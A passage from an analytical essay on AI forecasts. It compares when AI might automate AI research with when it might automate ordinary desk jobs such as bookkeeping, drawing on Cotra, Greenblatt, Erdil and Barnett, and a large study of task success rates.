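Neither model dates the automation of ordinary jobs. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra came closer by defining the same three milestones for AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants needed to build and run AI. A sector reaches "adequacy" when AI could make some progress without any people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it more than losing all the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output.

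Cotra thought the automation of AI research was already very close to adequacy. Parity might take a couple of years after that, and supremacy less than a year more, because a company would by then effectively have millions of researchers. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills from far less data, including the skills needed for mining, electrical work and controlling robots. In her account, research is automated first because it produces machines that can learn the other jobs.

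Ryan Greenblatt used similar milestones in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which also gives Cotra's medians. His wider milestone covers everything needed to improve and maintain AI systems and to win wars, from construction to military strategy.

| Forecaster | Parity in AI research | Parity in the wider milestone | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
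| Cotra | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 2½ years |
| Greenblatt | Early 2031 | Late 2034 | About 3¾ years |

The gaps between the median dates are probably longer than the lag either forecaster expects. Greenblatt explains that each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these long delays add up, which pushes back the median date of the later milestone. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity arrives before 2035, his median wait between the two is about 1.75 years.

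Greenblatt had recently almost doubled his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had given agents two huge programming projects that were easy to check, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each. On a hard AI R&D task, also easy to check, they made progress equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of human work. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

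This was one person's informal test, and the AI R&D task involved improving something people had already optimised well. Still, the result fits these forecasts, which put coding well ahead of the rest of research. It also suggests that a company with an Automated Coder might still wait some time for an automated researcher. Greenblatt thinks agents' taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities, and that most AI research either depends on taste and judgement or takes a lot of resources to check.

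### An order that follows from the definitions

The definitions of the milestones in these models determine their order. In the AI Futures Model, a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it can't arrive earlier. AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks must be able to do AI research, so it can hardly arrive before the Superhuman AI Researcher. The simulation can change the gaps between these milestones but not their order, whatever the data.

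The model has no separate milestone for accountancy. Its last stage covers accountancy along with nearly everything else, so the model gives a date for automating the hardest office jobs, not typical ones. AI might do most bookkeeping before it can choose good experiments without making any of the model's dates wrong. The project also warns that its conversion from AI R&D abilities to general ones is very rough.

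Another of the project's calculations shows how little extrapolating separate trends can settle. In December 2025, the project estimated that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, at the end of 2031, the same month in which Lifland's median settings predicted a superhuman coder. The revenue extrapolation isn't a literal forecast, but if it held, AI would transform the economy before automating its own research.

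Cotra's and Greenblatt's milestones could come in either order, since a machine might run a factory without being able to do research, so their forecasts are real predictions about which comes first. But the wider milestones include mining and construction, which Moravec's paradox already gives a reason to expect to be automated late. A lag of two to four years behind AI research is therefore very little evidence of when office work such as accounting will be automated.

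### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Many of the faster forecasts depend on better AI speeding up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × *ε* × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the economists set the return at 1. The 6.5 measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities, and *ε* measures how much research effort increases with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if *ε* is above 1/6.5, which gives the 15% threshold.

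Their estimate of 9% per point comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code, when the benefit to programmers was unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period to meet the threshold.

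The conclusion is sensitive to the paper's assumptions, despite the gap between 9% and 15%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

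Research could be automated early even if the loop can't sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop is one in which progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power, but both have been growing quickly. In Kwa's sample runs, the percentage rate of software improvement gradually declines, and AI still automates 99% of AI R&D in the 2030s. The strength of the loop matters more for what happens afterwards, especially the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year.

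It is also hard to tell from the pace of progress alone whether the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that measures the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1.

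Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities also affects how soon automation would spread from research to the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow capabilities, with rapid progress in software and mathematics but slow progress in messier fields. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that learns new skills from little data, so other work would be automated soon afterward. Cunningham and colleagues accept that optimizing a narrow system for benchmark scores might produce a method for learning this way. If it doesn't, AI companies could automate much of their own research and still have no quick way to automate other people's jobs.

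## The argument that research jobs will be automated late after all

Forecasts that start from automated coding assume that AI can take over research before it can do most other jobs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that this was probably wrong. They predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over R&D.

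In their essay, they argue that R&D adds less to economic growth than AI company leaders think, so automating labour in general would be worth more. They also argue that research jobs demand such a wide range of abilities that any AI system able to do them could already do most other jobs. Only the second claim implies anything about the order in which jobs will be automated.

### How much research adds to growth

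US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed about the same amount. Private and public R&D together therefore explain roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more buildings and machines per worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

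In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Barnett restated this claim in terms of elasticities, which measure how strongly output responds to each input. If an input has elasticity *e*, doubling it multiplies output by 2^*e*. The essay puts the elasticity of labour at about 0.6 and suggests that R&D's is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Doubling labour would then raise output by about 52%, and doubling R&D by about 9%. Even if R&D inputs explained all the productivity growth that extra capital and labour don't, their elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling them would raise output by about 23%.

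These figures don't show which kind of work machines will be able to do first. Computers took over arithmetic early because it was easy for them, not because it was the most valuable work in the economy. Value can affect where AI is used first, since companies deploy it where it is profitable. Erdil and Barnett point out that a company captures only part of the benefit of its own research, which weakens its incentive to automate that research. But this argument applies poorly to an AI company that can use a better training method on its own next model.

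A reader asked whether the essay's authors believed in superintelligence at all. Barnett replied that he expected AI to eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, and said this didn't conflict with the essay. He also distinguished R&D from technological progress, which depends on infrastructure, tools and other labour as well as on researchers.

Barnett and Erdil agree about the order in which jobs will be automated, but their timelines differ by about twenty years. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Barnett's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year at 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's at 2055 to 2060.

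Automated AI research could be an exception to the growth figures, because it might improve itself. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would get far without more computing power for experiments. They know of no good estimate of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, so they borrow one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, *σ*, is about 0.7. In a standard model with two inputs, adding unlimited amounts of one can raise output by at most a factor of

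*s*^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*))

where *s* is the initial weight of the input that stays fixed. If experiments have half the weight, unlimited AI researchers could make research only about five times as productive.

AI research may not resemble a factory, though. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) acknowledged how little is known and called his arguments against a software-driven acceleration "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power at most doubled.

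### Fourteen tasks and twelve occupations

Erdil and Barnett asked whether purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability would be enough for each of the 14 tasks O\*NET lists for medical scientists. They were testing the impression that a scientist's job consists of things reasoning models do well, such as forming hypotheses, analysing data and writing code.

They answered yes for six tasks, including teaching and writing journal articles and grant applications. The other eight included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the six was among the five tasks that O\*NET rates most important. O\*NET's importance scores don't differ much, though, so the six tasks make up 43% of the list when counted equally and 40% when weighted by importance.

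Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three categories: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves "physical manipulation and advanced agency", where agency means pursuing a goal over many steps without supervision. A full replacement for a researcher would also need to work with images and other data as well as text, and to stay coherent over a long project with a lot of accumulated information.

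This is reasonable evidence that research involves more than reasoning, but weak evidence about when machines will do research. GPT-4.5 was judging one-line job descriptions, and everything it had learned about those jobs came from text. In 2023, GPT-4's labels for O\*NET tasks had only loosely matched the labels people gave.

The tasks are also very broad. "Study animal and human health and physiological processes" could describe a medical scientist's whole career. A task like that with the physical label might be almost entirely laboratory work, or it might be desk work with an occasional afternoon in the laboratory. The share of tasks in a category is therefore a poor guide to the share of working time. Even the labels assigned by hand are debatable. The paper counts conferring with health departments as abstract reasoning, yet lists coordination with human teams among the abilities AI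 would need beyond abstract reasoning.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4.5 sorted only the tasks of research occupations. A fair test would sort the tasks of more common jobs in the same way, including Erdil and Barnett's examples of shop workers, estate agents and IT professionals. Stocking shelves and showing people around a house also need physical presence, so without that comparison, a large share of physical tasks in research doesn't show that it will be automated later than other jobs.

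Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve tissue samples. Epoch's later list of over sixty AI research tasks is a much better guide. Erdil made a weaker claim about AI research, that automating it shouldn't be "much easier than automating remote work in general". Remote work here means jobs that people can do from home, which account for 46% of US wages. On this view, AI research would be automated at about the same time as other desk work, not after it.

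### Could an AI researcher already do the accounts?

The argument about abilities compares what different jobs require. If a medical scientist needs every ability that a bookkeeper needs, and more, then a machine that can replace the scientist can also replace the bookkeeper, so bookkeeping can't be automated later than medical science. The argument doesn't apply to AI researchers and plumbers, because plumbers need dexterity that AI researchers don't.

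AI research and bookkeeping are both desk work, and research seems to demand more of almost every ability. The argument that research will therefore be automated later assumes that abilities carry over from one field to another, which may not be true of AI. A system could keep track of a month-long software project but fail to keep track of a month-long audit, because its developers had given it thousands of programming exercises and hardly any audits.

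*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a gap of this kind. As the best AI talent concentrates on abilities that help with R&D, publicly available models would spend a year or two performing far below their potential at unrelated tasks. Automation would then come somewhat more abruptly for teachers and novelists than for researchers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues from a similar starting point that automating R&D wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence in every field.

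There is some evidence that developers' priorities matter. GDPval, an OpenAI test, compares models' work with that of people in 44 US occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that evaluators usually rated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 above people at software development, and connects this with AI developers' focus on automating their own jobs. Models did well when they were given the brief and all the data, and appeared to do less well in many occupations where people build up context slowly.

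That result doesn't fully support either view. It suggests that AI companies can automate their own kind of work sooner than other desk work, as the research-first view requires. But a researcher who has spent six months on a problem has also slowly built up context, so early automation of software work doesn't guarantee early automation of research.

### Reasons to replace researchers first anyway

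Even if AI research is no easier to automate than other desk work, companies may try to automate it first because replacing highly paid AI researchers saves more money. This matters most if AI workers are expensive to run, as Erdil expects. He thinks AI systems will get slower and more expensive as they take on long, multifaceted tasks, and will at first need at least as much computing power as the people they replace. An AI worker that cost $150,000 a year, for example, would save money if it replaced a researcher paid $500,000, but not if it replaced a bookkeeper paid $50,000. The same reasoning applies to financial traders, so it favours early automation of highly paid desk work in general, not just research.

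Research also seems to reward ability more than most jobs do. An exceptionally able researcher may be many times as productive as an average one, which is probably not true of bookkeepers. An AI system with unusual reasoning ability and many weaknesses might therefore be worth using in research before it is worth using elsewhere.

Some of those weaknesses would matter less in research, because a failed idea usually costs only the time and computing power spent on it. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is

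1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An AI that succeeds only 5% of the time could still be useful in research, though not in surgery, because 50 independent attempts would give it a 92% chance of at least one success. But somebody has to recognise the successful attempt, and in AI research that can mean running 50 experiments. The argument for early automation is therefore strong for changes that a company can test cheaply and much weaker for those that require a large training run.

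Davidson had already given two further reasons in 2023: few regulations stand in the way of automating AI research, and AI companies understand the work. The companies also have private records of it, such as the full history of changes to their code.

One argument for late automation is that researchers try to do things nobody has done, so past examples are less useful as training data than they are for routine work. An accountant has established methods and can tell when the books balance, while a researcher may have to invent both the method and the test of success.

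One reader in the LessWrong discussion rejected the essay's explanation of why people expect research to be automated early, and argued that the reason is how valuable research is. By this reasoning, money spent on automating one narrow task could instead go toward creating 100,000 artificial researchers, who could automate 100,000 tasks. The reader added that human researchers are a bottleneck, since each takes 28 years to raise and train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day.

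This explains well why companies would try to build artificial researchers, but it doesn't show that they would succeed early. If artificial researchers turn out to be hard to build, companies will automate the narrow tasks in the meantime. Barnett's answers in that discussion were about the value of research, so they didn't resolve this disagreement about the order of automation.

Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a startup that the Dwarkesh Podcast describes as "dedicated to fully automating work". The essay had argued that AI companies would profit more from automating ordinary office tasks than from building models with the reasoning ability of Nobel laureates. He now has a commercial interest in that argument, much as AI companies have an interest in the claim that they will soon automate research.

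### Rising tides and crashing waves

Neither side of this argument had much data on how well AI does ordinary work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has since provided much more. Its preliminary results, from March 2026, covered over 3,000 O\*NET tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations by workers. By July, it covered 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations, and its main conclusion was the same.

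The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. For each task they wrote one or two realistic examples, gave each example to five of 41 models, and asked people with experience of the work to score the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without editing. The models reached this standard 60% of the time.

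The title refers to two ways in which AI might improve. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get steadily better at short and long tasks together. The two differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR, but theirs was much flatter. In METR's formula, the steepness *k* would be about 0.12 for the tasks Mertens and colleagues used and 0.47 for METR's. A model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks on the flatter curve, but only 34% on METR's.

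So the results showed little sign of abrupt surges on narrow sets of tasks. A flat curve also makes it misleading to measure progress by the length of task that models can do at a given success rate, as is popular. That length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data, but each doubling required very little improvement because doubling a task's length lowered the chance of success by only about two percentage points. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report that success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

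They also broke down the success rates by job family:

| Job family | Success rate | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
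| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Models scored highest on repair work because the study covers only its paperwork, not the repairs. Among desk jobs, models did better at office support, which includes bookkeeping clerks, than at science or computing. Based on the pooled curve, longer tasks in science account for very roughly half of its nine-point gap with office support. Models scored the same on computing as on business and financial operations, which includes accountants.

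These figures show no lead for research over other desk work, which fits what Erdil and Barnett expected. Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models had improved by broadly similar amounts in most job families. This finding is more relevant to the order of automation than the flat curve is, because models could improve evenly across short and long tasks and still improve faster in one occupation than in another.

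But the study could hardly have detected a lead in agentic coding. Each model got a single prompt containing everything it needed and had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or using software, so it could not use the trial and error that makes coding agents effective. The models also varied in age and size, and the newest dated from the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, the best models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality. That still wouldn't automate whole jobs. If a worker does 20 separate tasks and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 36% chance of getting them all right. Mertens and colleagues consider it optimistic to assume that recent trends will continue, because growth in computing power may slow. Their projection also leaves out the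 possibility that automated research speeds up progress, so it can't be used as evidence against it.

### How the argument has aged

When Erdil and Barnett wrote their essay, AI could already help with code but rarely finished a long task on its own. They treated complex computer use as a further obstacle, separate from abstract reasoning. Coding agents have since made that obstacle much smaller for software. Among research jobs, the essay's argument has weakened most for AI research, because that work happens mostly on computers.

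The essay also cited past automation of research. Libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had automated significant parts of the work, and Erdil and Barnett described the benefits as "rather marginal". The acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic is more than marginal, and it came before AI had taken over a large share of conventional jobs. The essay had expected AI to take over those jobs before any large acceleration in science and technology. However, METR's measurement covers one company, not science as a whole. It also supports the essay's point about bottlenecks, because progress sped up much less than coding did.

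Their case has held up best for laboratory work. A coding agent can analyse the data from an electron microscope, but somebody still has to prepare the sample and put it in. Fully automating the work of medical scientists, chemists and most other experimental researchers still requires capable robots or laboratories built around machines. AI could do a great deal of office work before those are available.

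Long projects are a less certain case. Agents have improved quickly at long programming tasks with a clear goal, which undermines the general claim that AI can't stay coherent for hours. But a research project can last months, and its goal often changes along the way. If an AI system still needs a person to notice when the question has changed, it can do much of the researcher's work but can't fully replace the researcher.

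In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI applied this distinction to his own work. He forecast when AI could do particular tasks of his well enough that he would want to use the result. One task was to replicate the interactive web interface for Epoch's GATE model, which has over forty parameters. For another, he allowed the AI two rounds of comments from him, as he might with a colleague. He added that his forecasts didn't mean he expected to lose his job by early 2029.
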